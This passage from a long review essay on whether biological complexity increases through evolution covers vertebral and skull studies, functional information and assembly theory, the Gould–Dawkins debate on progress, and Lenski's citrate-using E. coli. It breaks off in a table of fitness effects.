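In *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023) studied a far larger sample of 1,136 species, all of them living. They counted the vertebrae in each animal's neck, chest and lower back, and ignored their shapes. On their main measures, a spine is more complex if it has more vertebrae and if the regions have more equal numbers. Hoffmann's two-toed sloth has 6, 23 and 3 vertebrae in these regions, and the southern long-nosed armadillo has 7, 9 and 5. The sloth has 11 more vertebrae,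 but its spine counts as much simpler because most of its vertebrae are in the chest.

Li and colleagues estimated the ancestors' values from the family tree and found that increases outnumbered decreases and were larger on average. Lineages that were already complex tended to gain more, though this relationship was weak. But when they applied Wang's method, only about 25 to 32 per cent of the lopsidedness came from within the major groups of mammals. They therefore concluded that the trend was mainly passive, with a driven component.

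Both results can be right. A uniform bias could produce more increases than decreases while adding little to the lopsidedness within groups. The direction of change may also have differed between groups. For example, estimated complexity fell on the branches leading to bats and to the egg-laying mammals, but rose on the branches leading to marsupials and to placental mammals as a whole.

### Reptile spines and the special status of mammals

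Many biologists have treated the mammalian spine, with its distinct regions, as the peak of a long increase in complexity that began with fish. Roberts and Head (2026), in *Evolution of the reptile spine reveals independent trajectories to axial skeletal complexity*, tested this view with 96 species, most of them living or extinct reptiles, including birds. They marked 25 points on three-dimensional scans of each vertebra except the first two in the neck, which form a distinct unit in almost all land vertebrates.

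To count regions, they plotted how the shape of the vertebrae changes along each spine and fitted one to six straight-line segments to each plot. More segments always fit better, so they used a score that penalises extra ones. They also measured the average difference in shape between every pair of vertebrae in a spine.

There is an estimated 70 per cent probability that the common ancestor of reptiles and mammals had a spine with three regions. Spines with four regions then evolved at least four times. All the living crocodilians in the sample have four regions, as do most of the lizards and about a third of the birds. The number fell in the lineage leading to modern birds, which have between two and four.

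The number of regions in the spine did not correspond to how much the vertebrae differed from one another. Lizards had more regions than birds on average, but their vertebrae differed less, and many of the lizards' regions are too subtle to see by eye. Vertebrae differed more in larger reptiles, perhaps because a heavier body puts more varied stresses on the spine. They also differed more in flying species, whose flexible necks contrast with their stiff backs.

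Roberts and Head found no sign that mammals are uniquely complex by either measure, but they included only four mammals and their extinct relatives, a small basis for a claim about all mammals. Earlier work had found five regions in some mammals. Roberts and Head attribute this to using only part of the shape data, which can inflate the number of regions.

As in the synapsid study, models with shifts between optima fitted better than a random walk. Roberts and Head conclude that complexity rose and fell with the demands of different ways of life, with no single steady trend. Their results do not exclude a bias towards increase. The number of regions rose from three to four on four separate occasions, which resembles the parallel increases in crustaceans, but it fell in the lineage leading to birds. The species studied had only three possible values, which also left little room for a long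 trend to appear.

### Skulls with fewer bones

The skull is one of the clearest cases of a long-term loss of parts, a tendency biologists call Williston's law. *On trends and patterns in macroevolution* describes how the number of skull and jaw bones fell for about 150 million years in the lineage leading to mammals, as some bones disappeared and others fused. *Evolutionary and ontogenetic changes of the anatomical organization and modularity* reports the same pattern in both main branches of the archosaurs, the one that includes crocodiles and the one that includes dinosaurs and birds. This repeated loss suggests a bias towards fewer parts, just as the crustacean pairs suggest a bias towards more kinds of parts.

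Whether the skull became simpler depends on the measure. *Anatomical Network Analysis Shows Decoupling of Modular Lability and Complexity* treats the skull as a network, with bones as points and the contacts between them as links. Bones with few contacts tended to disappear and well-connected ones tended to fuse, so the remaining bones became more densely connected and more different from each other. By these measures, the skull became more complex.

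However, density is a questionable measure of complexity because fusion can raise it almost automatically. Suppose four bones form a row, each touching the next, with three of six possible contacts. If the middle two fuse, the remaining three bones have two of three possible contacts. Density has risen from a half to two-thirds, although the skull has lost a bone and a contact. The growing differences between bones are better evidence of increasing complexity, since fusion alone does not guarantee them.

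### The shapes that life does not use

*Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* makes a much broader comparison, from bacteria to trees. It reduces 944 specimens of 839 living species to flat silhouettes, and each silhouette to a branching line through its middle. It then measures how densely each silhouette and each line fills space, and how uneven each one is. For comparison, it also measures 15,389 artificial shapes, some drawn by hand and others generated by a formula.

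Living things occupied about 0.04 per cent of the range that the artificial shapes covered, and this is probably an overestimate because other artificial shapes could extend the range. Most organisms are rounded, threadlike or densely branched. Hardly any are extremely uneven, with a small, dense body and a few very long, thin appendages, and the species that come closest are mostly single-celled. The variety of shapes increased from bacteria to single-celled eukaryotes but decreased from those to multicellular organisms, so the additional level of nesting in multicellular organisms did not widen the range of shapes.

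The researchers suggest that the space is empty partly because very thin appendages break easily and have little room for living tissue. Mutation may also favour simple shapes, because repetitive patterns need fewer instructions and more genetic routes lead to them. In models of leaves and teeth, random mutations tend to simplify forms that are already complex. This is hard to reconcile with the zero-force law, under which random change should generally make parts more different. Maximum complexity could still rise, as long as very complex forms become increasingly rare.

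These measurements cannot show a trend because they cover only living species. Silhouettes also leave out internal organs and cell types, which make up much of an animal's structural complexity. The study is better evidence about which outlines are possible than about how complex animals have become.

### Why the results conflict

Researchers disagree partly because they measure complexity differently. Li and colleagues rank whales and dolphins among the mammals with the most complex backs, because many of them have similar numbers of vertebrae in the chest and lower back. But judged by the shape of their vertebrae, they have some of the simplest spines of any mammal. Complexity could rise on one measure and fall on the other, so a claim that the mammalian spine became more complex means little unless the measure is specified.

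Researchers also had different evidence about the past from one another. All living mammals descend from animals that lived after the cynodont step, so a study of living mammals alone could not detect it, however many species it included. Jones and colleagues found it because they had fossils from before and after the step.

Estimating ancestors causes a related problem, because the usual methods place an ancestor's value between those of its known descendants. Suppose an ancestor had three kinds of part and its four living descendants have seven, eight, eight and nine. The estimate would be about eight, which implies one increase and one decrease, even though every lineage actually gained at least four kinds. Gregory notes that ancestors inferred without fossils are especially unreliable when there has been a trend, which is when researchers most need them. The error in this example hides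 a rise, so it does not explain the bias towards increase that Li and colleagues found, but it makes the size of that bias uncertain.

Counts of cell types in living animals suggest that the maximum has risen since animals first appeared, but they would not show whether a group once had more types than it has now. Biologists have also studied vertebrates, especially humans, far more closely than other animals, so they have probably distinguished more cell types in vertebrates.

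Studies may find increases partly because of which animals they examine. McShea warned that in most of the early studies, researchers could see a trend before they measured anything, which may have influenced their choice of groups. Repeated parts also tend to be alike when they first evolve, so almost any later change makes them more different. If the limbs of Palaeozoic crustaceans were still nearly uniform, their descendants had little room to become simpler, and the 12 pairs would be weaker evidence of a driven trend. Adamowicz said in Science 2.0's *Increased complexity is this the first rule of evolution* that the result applies to animals whose bodies are made of repeated units, and that the trend does not describe the history of all life, since bacteria remain among the most successful organisms.

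These studies also assume that a change in one structure, such as a limb or a spine, reflects a change in the whole animal. McShea pointed out that nobody had tested this assumption. The lineage leading to mammals gives reason to doubt it, because the vertebrae became more varied while the skull lost bones.

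## The proposed law that selection increases functional information

Counts of legs and vertebrae can conflict because each describes only one structure. The biologist Christoph Adami proposed measuring complexity by how much information the genome holds about the environment. Selection keeps the DNA letters that matter for survival the same in nearly every member of a population, while mutation makes the other letters vary. Comparing the genomes of many members therefore shows which parts selection is maintaining.

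### How much a genome reveals about its environment

Adami's measure uses entropy, which describes how unpredictable a letter is. If the four DNA letters occur at a site in proportions p, the site's entropy is −Σ p log2 p. It reaches its maximum of 2 bits when the letters are equally common and is zero when every copy has the same letter. The information at the site is the maximum entropy minus the observed entropy.

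Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, compares 33 versions of an *E. coli* gene for transfer RNA, a molecule that helps build proteins. Position 28 has the letter C in 17 versions, T in six, and A and G in five each. Its entropy is about 1.77 bits out of a possible 2, so it holds only about 0.23 bits of information.

Adding up the information at each site gives an estimate for a whole gene or protein. Adami did this for a 57-site section of a protein that guides embryonic development. Each site can have any of 20 amino acids, so it can hold up to 4.3 bits. Rodents and primates separated about 100 million years ago, and some sites now hold more information in one group than in the other. But the whole section holds about 109 bits in rodents and 110 in primates, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

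The sum misses information in the relationships between sites. In the folded transfer RNA, position 28 pairs with position 42, and each letter at one site always has the same partner at the other. Measured separately, the two sites seem to hold about 0.5 bits, but together they hold about 2.2.

### Selection as Maxwell's demon

In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) compare selection to Maxwell's demon, a tiny being that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined in 1867. The demon guards a door between two containers of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one container becomes hot and the other cold, creating order out of disorder. They treat each mutation as a random measurement of the environment, and selection keeps only the results that help organisms survive.

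In a population at equilibrium in a fixed environment, every site varies as much as it can without reducing fitness. Selection removes mutations that damage useful sites. When a mutation creates a useful new function, the sites that function needs stop varying, so total entropy falls and information rises, as long as the genome's length is fixed. Adding useless letters to the genome doesn't change the amount of information at first, because they add as much entropy as length, but they provide space to store more later.

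Adami and colleagues tested this in Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which the EQU function later evolved. Their population had 3,600 programs, each fixed at 100 instructions. In one stretch of 203 generations, a new function raised the information in the dominant program from about 49 to 55 instructions' worth. The estimate rose throughout the experiment, apart from small drops after each major improvement. These drops corrected temporary overestimates. When a successful program takes over, its useless instructions spread with it and look as if selection is maintaining them, until mutation makes them vary again.

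Adami and colleagues' argument that complexity must increase in these conditions has a gap, because a fitter program can contain less information. For example, a program that needs ten instructions for a task might evolve a faster method that needs only six. Its fitness would rise, but four sites would become free to vary, so the measured information would fall. Adami and colleagues would reply that such a population had not yet reached equilibrium, but a real population may wait a very long time for the mutation that makes the shorter method possible.

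The argument also requires a constant environment. If fish move into a dark cave, the genes for their eyes no longer hold information about what helps them survive, and mutation gradually scrambles them. Adami and colleagues, like Krakauer, accept that simple environments produce only simple genomes.

The population must also be large, or every member may acquire a harmful mutation by chance. They limit the strict version of their claim to asexual populations, because they think sex can let harmful mutations accumulate. In MacKay and Watkins's models, however, recombination greatly increased how much information selection could gain or maintain.

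Mutation must also be rare enough for selection to remove the damage it causes. In the Avida experiment, each instruction had a 1 per cent chance of changing when a program copied itself. About 50 instructions mattered, so roughly 60 per cent of copies had no errors in those instructions. At a 10 per cent error rate, only about one copy in 200 would have escaped damage, and the population would have lost information.

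Peck and Waxman point out that counting the sites that selection maintains can overstate the information in a genome. If all 5 million sites in a genome interact, the genome gets stuck after a few improvements. Selection still maintains every site, so the count comes to 10 million bits. They estimate the true figure at about 24 bits, the amount a breeder could reliably communicate by choosing which sequences are fit and letting someone else read the evolved genome.

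Other researchers have measured the information gained through selection by comparing populations. Motoo Kimura in 1961, and later Steven Frank, compared the mix of types before and after selection. Hledík and colleagues compared evolution with and without selection. Peck and Waxman object that these measures can exceed the number of bits needed to specify any possible genome. They prefer a measure based on how many possible types would be at least as fit as the one that evolved.

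### How functional information works

Their measure is close to one that the biologist Jack Szostak proposed in 2003. Functional information applies to any function that a set of possible configurations can perform to different degrees. If F is the fraction of configurations that perform it at least as well as a chosen level, the functional information at that level is

I = −log2 F.

If one RNA sequence in a million binds to a target molecule well enough, the functional information, I, is about 20 bits. If only one in a trillion does, I is about 40 bits. Each extra bit means successful sequences are half as common. Functional information is zero if every sequence binds well enough and undefined if none does.

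An RNA strand with n letters has 4^n possible sequences, so its functional information cannot exceed 2n bits. A function that requires 40 bits therefore needs a strand of at least 20 letters. A function that a ten-letter strand can perform requires at most 20 bits. There are only about a million possible ten-letter sequences, so a small pool of random RNA would probably include one that works.

Szostak also measured functional information in the laboratory. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* describes how he made many RNA strands, isolated those that bound to a target, mutated them slightly and repeated the process. The functional information of the best strands rose towards the theoretical maximum. In 2007 Szostak and the mineralogist Robert Hazen found a similar rise, sometimes in sudden jumps, in evolving computer programs.

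### A law for stars, minerals and life

Hazen wanted a measure that would apply to non-living things as well. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, a group that includes Hazen, point out that the classical laws of physics include none about increasing complexity. They propose that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They think the law applies to any system that meets three conditions:

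1. It has many interacting parts that can combine in a very large number of ways.
2. Some process keeps generating different combinations.
3. Some combinations are more likely to persist because of what they do or how stable they are.

Stars begin mostly as hydrogen and helium. Nuclear fusion, stellar explosions and collisions between dead stars turn these into more than 100 elements with about 2,000 isotopes, and the more stable nuclei last. The first minerals, about 20 kinds, condensed around ageing stars. Heat, pressure, water and eventually life produced many more, and mineralogists have now described over 5,900 on Earth. In living things, mutation and recombination generate genetic combinations, and natural selection determines which persist.

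Wong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of selection. The simplest favours things that last without doing anything. A mineral from deep inside the Earth may survive at the surface, where another form would be more stable, because there is too little energy to rearrange its atoms. The second kind favours processes that keep themselves going. A hurricane or an organism constantly replaces its material, but it lasts as long as it can use energy from its surroundings. The third kind favours systems that can keep developing new functions. Flight, for example, gave animals new ways to find food and escape danger.

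The third kind is the least secure. Insect wings may have regulated temperature before they were useful for flight, and selection could have favoured them for that immediate benefit. But many of the benefits of a general ability to invent new functions come later, so it can spread only if the lineages that have it gain enough from it before they lose it or die out.

The proposed law is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy tends to increase. A star or an organism can become more ordered if it releases enough heat to increase disorder elsewhere. Hazen and Wong developed the proposal for general readers in *Time's Second Arrow* (2026). The title refers to the idea that rising functional information, like rising entropy, gives time a direction.

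### Assembly theory as a rival measure

The physicist Sara Walker and the chemist Lee Cronin have proposed a different measure, which does not require specifying a function. Their assembly theory starts with an object's assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to make it from basic parts when earlier products can be reused. The word BANANA takes four steps: join N to A, join two copies of NA, join B to A, and join BA to NANA. A word with six different letters would take five. The measure also includes the number of copies, because a complicated object might form once by accident but is unlikely to do so thousands of times. *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* gives the formula for a collection of N objects as A = Σ e^a (n − 1)/N, where a is the assembly index of each kind of object and n is its number of copies. Each additional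 step multiplies a kind's contribution by about 2.7, and a kind with only one object contributes nothing. Arizona State University's *New 'assembly theory' unifies physics and biology to explain evolution, complexity* (2023) describes A as the amount of selection needed to produce the collection.

Hector Zenil and colleagues argue that the assembly index adds nothing to older measures. Repetition makes BANANA quicker to assemble, but it also makes the word easier to compress, and *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024) claims that simple statistical methods make the theory redundant. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* defends the theory with proofs that the index differs from entropy and from several standard compression methods. These proofs do not fully answer the criticism, because two measures can differ mathematically and still rank most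 real molecules in much the same order. The criticism does not apply to functional information, which depends on what an object does.

Hazen and colleagues have also criticised assembly theory. They calculated that some non-living compounds could have assembly indices above 15, a level the theory's supporters had associated with life. *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* replies that calculated values are not enough and that Hazen's group should measure the compounds.

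Michael Lynch objects to the theory's use of the word "selection". Evolution also depends on mutation and drift, and producing an object is different from making it more common once it exists. Many identical complex molecules may be good evidence that something living made them, but they do not show how much selection contributed to their structure.

### What follows from the definition alone

For a fixed function and a fixed set of possible configurations, part of the 2023 law is true by definition, so no experiment could refute that part. If selection makes an RNA strand bind more tightly, the fraction of possible strands that bind at least that tightly cannot increase, so functional information cannot fall.

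Experiments are needed to show whether selection improves the function at all. A population can get stuck at a fitness valley, lose a useful variant by drift, or mutate too fast to keep its gains. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that evolution can slow or stop, for example when a planet freezes and hardly any new minerals form. But if they explain every failure by saying the law's conditions were missing, the law rules out very little. For the law to make a risky prediction, they would have to specify in advance how much variation and selection is enough.

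Wong and colleagues also say that functional information can rise because more configurations become possible. This does not follow from the definition, under which new configurations raise functional information only if they make successful ones rarer. Suppose a function needs one exact sequence of ten RNA letters. Among ten-letter strands, about one in a million works, so the functional information is 20 bits. If strands grow to 20 letters and the sequence can be anywhere in them, it could start at any of 11 positions. About one strand in 95,000 now works, so the functional information falls to 16.5 bits, even though there are a million times as many possible strands.

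### Choosing the function

Functional information can be calculated only for a chosen function. An enzyme may have a great deal of it for the reaction it speeds up and none for most others. Wong and colleagues argue that this does not make the measure subjective, because researchers can state the function and the environment objectively. Researchers could do this in Szostak's experiments because they had decided that binding would determine which strands survived.

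In nature, nobody chooses the function, and a researcher who picks one afterwards can find an increase in almost any change. When Spiegelman's RNA lost its ability to infect bacteria and became faster to copy, its functional information fell for infection and rose for copying speed. Wong and colleagues allow for this by limiting the law to functions under selection, and note that shrinking can raise functional information for the selected function.

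Fitness is the obvious choice of function for organisms. Peck and Waxman's measure, which they call reproductive information, is always within 4 bits of the functional information for fitness. It responds immediately when the environment changes, whereas Adami's measure lags until mutation and selection have changed the population. But minerals do not reproduce, so Wong and colleagues use persistence for them. A bit of functional information for a mineral's persistence has no clear relation to a bit for a bacterium's fitness. Wong told Quanta Magazine that information might be a basic quantity of the universe, like mass or energy. But an object's functional information, unlike its mass, depends on which function is considered.

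Some writers have already adopted the law without its precise definition of functional information. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a 2026 review, describes functional information as a system's ability to maintain itself and carry out functions. A system could improve at both without anyone knowing what fraction of its possible configurations would do as well, which is the quantity the precise definition depends on.

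### Measuring it in a cell, a mineral or a moon

Finding that fraction is usually impossible. An RNA strand of 100 letters has about 10^60 possible sequences, far too many to make or test. A researcher who studies only a few cannot rule out that many of the others work equally well. Szostak's experiments succeeded because the strands were short and binding was easy to test.

Researchers can make the problem manageable by considering fewer candidates. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) considers 160 short strands that might help a simple simulated cell survive. Helping the cell survive requires only 1.34 bits of functional information, which means that about 40 per cent of the strands would work. This figure applies only to those 160 strands, because the full range was too large to examine.

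For real organisms, Peck and Waxman suggest studying a small part of the genome or a physical trait such as eye length. Even ten DNA sites have over a million combinations, and the result applies only if the rest of the genome stays the same. Physical traits may be easier to study, since researchers can measure the fitness of a few eye lengths and estimate the values between them. Neither method gives a total for the whole organism, because its parts affect one another's usefulness.

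Hazen concedes that nobody can calculate functional information for a single living cell, and that for most physical objects the calculation is impossible even in principle. He compares this to the asteroid belt, whose exact motions are also too complicated to calculate, although engineers can still steer spacecraft through it. The comparison would be stronger if biologists had a similar approximation for cells and could tell how far off it was, as engineers can by observing where the asteroids go.

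Minerals provide more data, but the data don't measure functional information. According to Wong and colleagues, the average chemical and structural information in minerals has risen over billions of years. This information describes how varied a crystal's atoms and their arrangement are, so it is closer to structural complexity. Measuring functional information would require knowing what fraction of possible minerals could last as long as a given one. Life also caused part of the rise in the number of minerals, because photosynthesis added oxygen to the atmosphere, which made many new minerals possible.

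The most specific prediction concerns Titan, a moon of Saturn with a thick atmosphere and no known life. Sunlight breaks down methane there, releasing hydrogen and producing compounds such as acetylene that settle on the surface. Wong and colleagues suggest that the acetylene may turn into graphene, a sheet of carbon that holds hydrogen well. The stored hydrogen could then react with other compounds to make new methane, which would help the atmosphere last. NASA's planned Dragonfly mission could look for signs of this chemistry.

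Finding graphene would show that it forms on Titan, but not that it became common because it stores hydrogen. Any new methane would spread through the whole atmosphere, so patches of ground with graphene would gain no advantage over patches without it. Graphene might spread because new layers grow on old ones, but that would happen whether or not it stored hydrogen. If the mission found no graphene, supporters could say that selection on Titan was too weak.

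Walker doubts that anyone can test the law objectively, and asks what researchers would look for in an experiment and how they would control it. For RNA, they could compare strands under selection with strands copied and mutated without it. A positive result would confirm that selection works in a test tube, which nobody disputes, but would reveal little about whether the law holds for stars or minerals.

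The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman welcomes the proposal, but he also argues that living things keep creating possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand, so "we don't even know what can happen." If he is right, there is no complete list of configurations from which to calculate F. The measure would then work better for systems with a fixed set of possibilities, such as short RNA strands, than for the open-ended evolution that Wong and colleagues most want to explain.

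### Whether more functional information means more complexity

Functional information measures rarity, and rare things can be simple. If a row of 23 As were the only sequence that performed some function, it would have as much functional information as the line from *Hamlet* has in the phrase-matching model.

Complexity can also rise without any change in functional information. Two configurations that perform a function equally well have the same functional information for it, however many parts each has. For example, a ring in the fungal proton pump gained a third kind of protein. If the new ring works only as well as the old one, the added protein did not increase its functional information.

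Lynch (2025), in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, criticizes both the law and assembly theory, and says there is no evidence that selection constantly pushes organisms toward greater complexity. The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes the main arguments in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), on Why Evolution Is True. Ribosomes, which build proteins, are more complex in eukaryotes than in bacteria but no faster or more accurate. Many parasites have evolved simpler genomes, and animals have lost the ability to make several amino acids that their ancestors could.

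These examples count against a law of increasing complexity, but they do not refute the 2023 law as stated, because a parasite can lose genes while becoming better at whatever selection favours. However, Wong and colleagues cannot rely on this defence and also say the law explains why the universe becomes more complex. Lynch goes too far in saying they give no useful definition of function or information, since their formula is exact whenever the function and the possible configurations are known. His complaint that they offer no method or data for organisms is harder to answer.

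Root-Bernstein (2024) raised a related objection in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, a letter to the journal that published the law. She argued that complexity evolves like any other trait, and that the proposal ignores how widespread simple organisms are. She also objected to the phrase "selection for" and considered the proposal human-centred. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) said that the phrase does not imply an agent with a goal, and that they never ranked humans above other species. They added that bacteria may look simple only when biologists study them one cell at a time, because most live in communities that share nutrients and divide tasks.

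The point about bacteria is fair, but it concerns communities rather than organisms. Wong and colleagues go further and say that the functional information of the whole biosphere has clearly increased since life began, but they do not specify the biosphere's function or calculate a value. The biosphere does contain more kinds of organism than it did at the start, but a passive trend would produce that too.

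Lynch attributes increases in cellular complexity to drift and says they occur in only a few lineages. Coyne agrees with most of the critique but disputes that the lineages are few, since most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors. Drift could explain a ribosome with extra parts and no better performance, but not the doubled genome of snowflake yeast, which selection for size maintained.

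## Whether rising complexity amounts to progress

Discussions of evolutionary progress often conflate three claims: that living things become more complex, that they become better adapted, and that the outcome is more valuable. None of these implies the next. A parasite that loses genes while getting better at infecting its host has become simpler and better adapted, and its host is worse off.

Complexity can grow without any gain in adaptation. Fungi, for example, depend on a third kind of protein in their proton pump, but researchers found no sign that it does anything new. Better adaptation does not guarantee a better outcome either. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good.

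In 1994 Sober defined progress as directional change plus values, so biology alone cannot establish it. Desmond, in *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress*, replies that "better" can also mean something independent of human values, such as better at competing in a given environment. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it supports only a claim about progress in adaptation, not in complexity.

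Physical measures have the same limitation. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson ranks systems by how much energy flows through each gram per second. The science writer Chorost (2012) gives the figures as 2 ergs for a star, 3,000 to 6,000 for a houseplant, 20,000 for a human body and 2 million for a technological society. Systems that appeared later in the universe's history tend to score higher, but a higher score isn't necessarily progress, since a society could raise its score by wasting more fuel.

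### What Gould and Dawkins disagreed about

In *Full House*, Gould accepted that the most complex organisms have become more complex over time, and that average complexity may have risen too. Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002) describes this as a concession. Its author, Robert Wright, had criticised Gould for not making it earlier. Gould still denied that the rise was progress, because he thought lineages had merely spread away from a lower limit on complexity. He considered bacteria the most successful organisms throughout the history of life.

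Gould also argued that natural selection gives no reason to expect progress. It adapts organisms to local conditions, which change more or less at random over millions of years as seas advance and retreat and the climate cools and warms. A lineage that adapts to these changes will therefore evolve in no consistent direction. The woolly mammoth coped with cold better than a modern elephant does, but it was not a better elephant in general. Gould treated culture separately. Kirkus Reviews notes that he credited inventions such as writing with rapid technical progress, but preferred to call this cultural "change" rather than evolution.

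In *Human chauvinism* (1997), a review of Stephen Jay Gould's *Full House*, Richard Dawkins agreed that ranking organisms by their resemblance to humans is a mistake, but he proposed another definition of progress. By his definition, a lineage progresses if it accumulates features that work together and make it better at its way of life. The evolution of the eye was progressive in this sense, and so is the evolution of any adaptation that cumulative selection builds over many steps.

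Dawkins also replied to the argument from random environments. The weather has no tendency to become more hostile, but enemies do, so an arms race between predators and prey can keep improving the same traits for a long time. The animals' chances of survival need not improve as a result. A modern gazelle might easily outrun the cheetahs its ancestors faced and still be as likely to be eaten as those ancestors were.

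Dawkins based his case for progress over the longest periods on changes in the capacity to evolve. A body made of repeated segments, for example, can gain a segment or specialise one without redesigning the rest. He thought that a few such innovations had made so many new forms possible that they deserved to count as progress in evolution itself.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Sterelny points out in *Dawkins Vs. Gould* that both men attributed complex organs to a long series of small changes. Gould did not deny that eyes improved, and Dawkins did not claim that most lineages become more complex. Gould was asking about all of life over its whole history, while Dawkins was mostly asking about single lineages over part of that history.

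They did disagree about how much contests between species direct evolution over long periods. The evidence is mixed. In Avida, parasites pushed their hosts towards harder functions, but contests can also end in stalemate or go in cycles. Desmond partly agrees with Gould, because the winner of a contest is better only in a particular environment, which may not last.

But Desmond also thinks Gould assumed too much. A trait such as body size wanders at random only if environments that favour an increase are about as common as those that favour a decrease, and nobody knows whether they are. Desmond argues that living things tend to evolve more and more ways to exploit differences between times and places. Migratory birds live off seasonal gluts that resident birds cannot use up, and some bacteria live on the waste of others. Each new species can also become food for another, so the opportunities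 do not run out. Such a trend would give evolution a direction, but it would not provide a way to rank every species. Desmond sees no way to say, for example, whether a deep-sea anglerfish or a mole exploits more of these differences. He has not tested whether the trend exists.

### Contingency and convergence

Gould also doubted progress because so much of life's history seemed to depend on accidents. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he described fossils from the Burgess Shale in Canada, which are about 500 million years old and include many body plans that no longer exist. If evolution could start again from that time, he argued, different body plans might survive and humans would probably never appear.

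Simon Conway Morris, one of the palaeontologists who had reinterpreted those fossils, took the opposite view. He emphasises convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Camera-like eyes have evolved at least six times, and flapping wings evolved separately in birds, bats and pterosaurs. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) adds that bacteria and the similar-looking archaea each evolved a rotating motor for swimming. Conway Morris believes that even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs affected only the timing of later evolution. Without it, he suggests, an ice age some 30 million years later would have given mammals and birds their chance, and tool users would eventually have hunted the remaining dinosaurs to extinction.

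Convergence is good evidence that lineages can evolve some traits from many starting points. It is weaker evidence about abilities that have evolved only once, such as human language. A list of convergent traits also leaves out the lineages that might have evolved them but did not. The story about the dinosaurs is also untestable.

"Contingency" has two meanings, which Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, takes from the philosopher John Beatty. It can mean that identical populations in identical environments may evolve differently, or that an outcome depends on what happened earlier. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains how the second kind can arise. If a mutation is useful only alongside certain earlier ones, its success depends on which mutations came first. Populations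 can still converge despite this dependence. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that starving populations repeatedly evolved in the same ways, even though many of the mutations were useful only after others.

### Citrate use in one population out of twelve

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain to see how similarly they would evolve. His group moves a little of each culture to fresh liquid every day and freezes samples every 500 generations, which it can revive later. The liquid contains a small amount of glucose and about 12 times as much citrate, which is there only because a 1950 recipe included it. *E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present, so a large supply of food went unused.

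In January 2003 one culture turned unusually cloudy because some of its bacteria had evolved the ability to live on citrate. The researchers first suspected contamination and restarted the population from a frozen sample, but it turned cloudy again within three weeks. Cells that could grow weakly on citrate had appeared by generation 31,500, and more efficient ones made the population several times larger soon after generation 33,000. The other eleven populations had not evolved the ability after more than 60,000 generations.

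A duplication had placed a copy of the gene for a citrate transporter next to a stretch of DNA that is active when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested whether this was just a very rare event or had depended on earlier mutations. Bacteria from later samples should be more likely than revived ancestors to evolve citrate use if earlier mutations mattered, and equally likely if the event was just rare.

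Altogether, the replays started from 270 sampled bacteria and produced 17 citrate-using mutants, which came from 13 of the starting bacteria, all from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria sampled in the first 15,000 generations.

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) then reconstructed the population's family tree. Three branches had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before citrate use evolved. In the branch where it evolved, 8 of the 37 bacteria tested produced citrate users in the replays, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two branches. Therefore, at least two earlier mutations probably made citrate use more likely to evolve, one before the branches separated and one afterwards.

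### The dispute over how rare the change was

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) deny that citrate use depended on a particular history. When their group grew another strain, K-12, with citrate as its only food, citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations. In cultures with some glucose, they appeared within two weeks when the researchers moved the bacteria to fresh liquid weekly instead of daily.

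The transporter expels another nutrient, succinate, each time it brings in citrate. K-12 can take the succinate back up, but Lenski's strain has a broken gene that prevents this, so it needed a second mutation to use citrate well. Minnich and Hovde estimate the chance of the first change at about 1 in 100,000 and of the second at about 1 in a billion, or 1 in 10^14 for both. By their count, the experiment had produced about 10^14 cells by generation 33,000, so they think the wait was about as long as chance would predict.

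This calculation could explain the wait, but not why only later samples succeeded in the replays. If the broken gene made the difference between weeks and decades, as Minnich and Hovde believe, citrate use did depend on the strain's history, though on events before the experiment began.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*, had already suggested why citrate use can evolve quickly in one experiment and slowly in another. They inserted an active copy of the transporter gene into the ancestor and into bacteria from different stages of Lenski's experiment, then measured its effect on fitness under the experiment's usual conditions.

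| Stage in the lineage that evolved citrate use | Average effect of the active gene on fitness |
|---|---|
| Ancestor and early bacteria | +1.7 per cent |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4 per cent |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4 per cent (may be zero) |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4 per cent |

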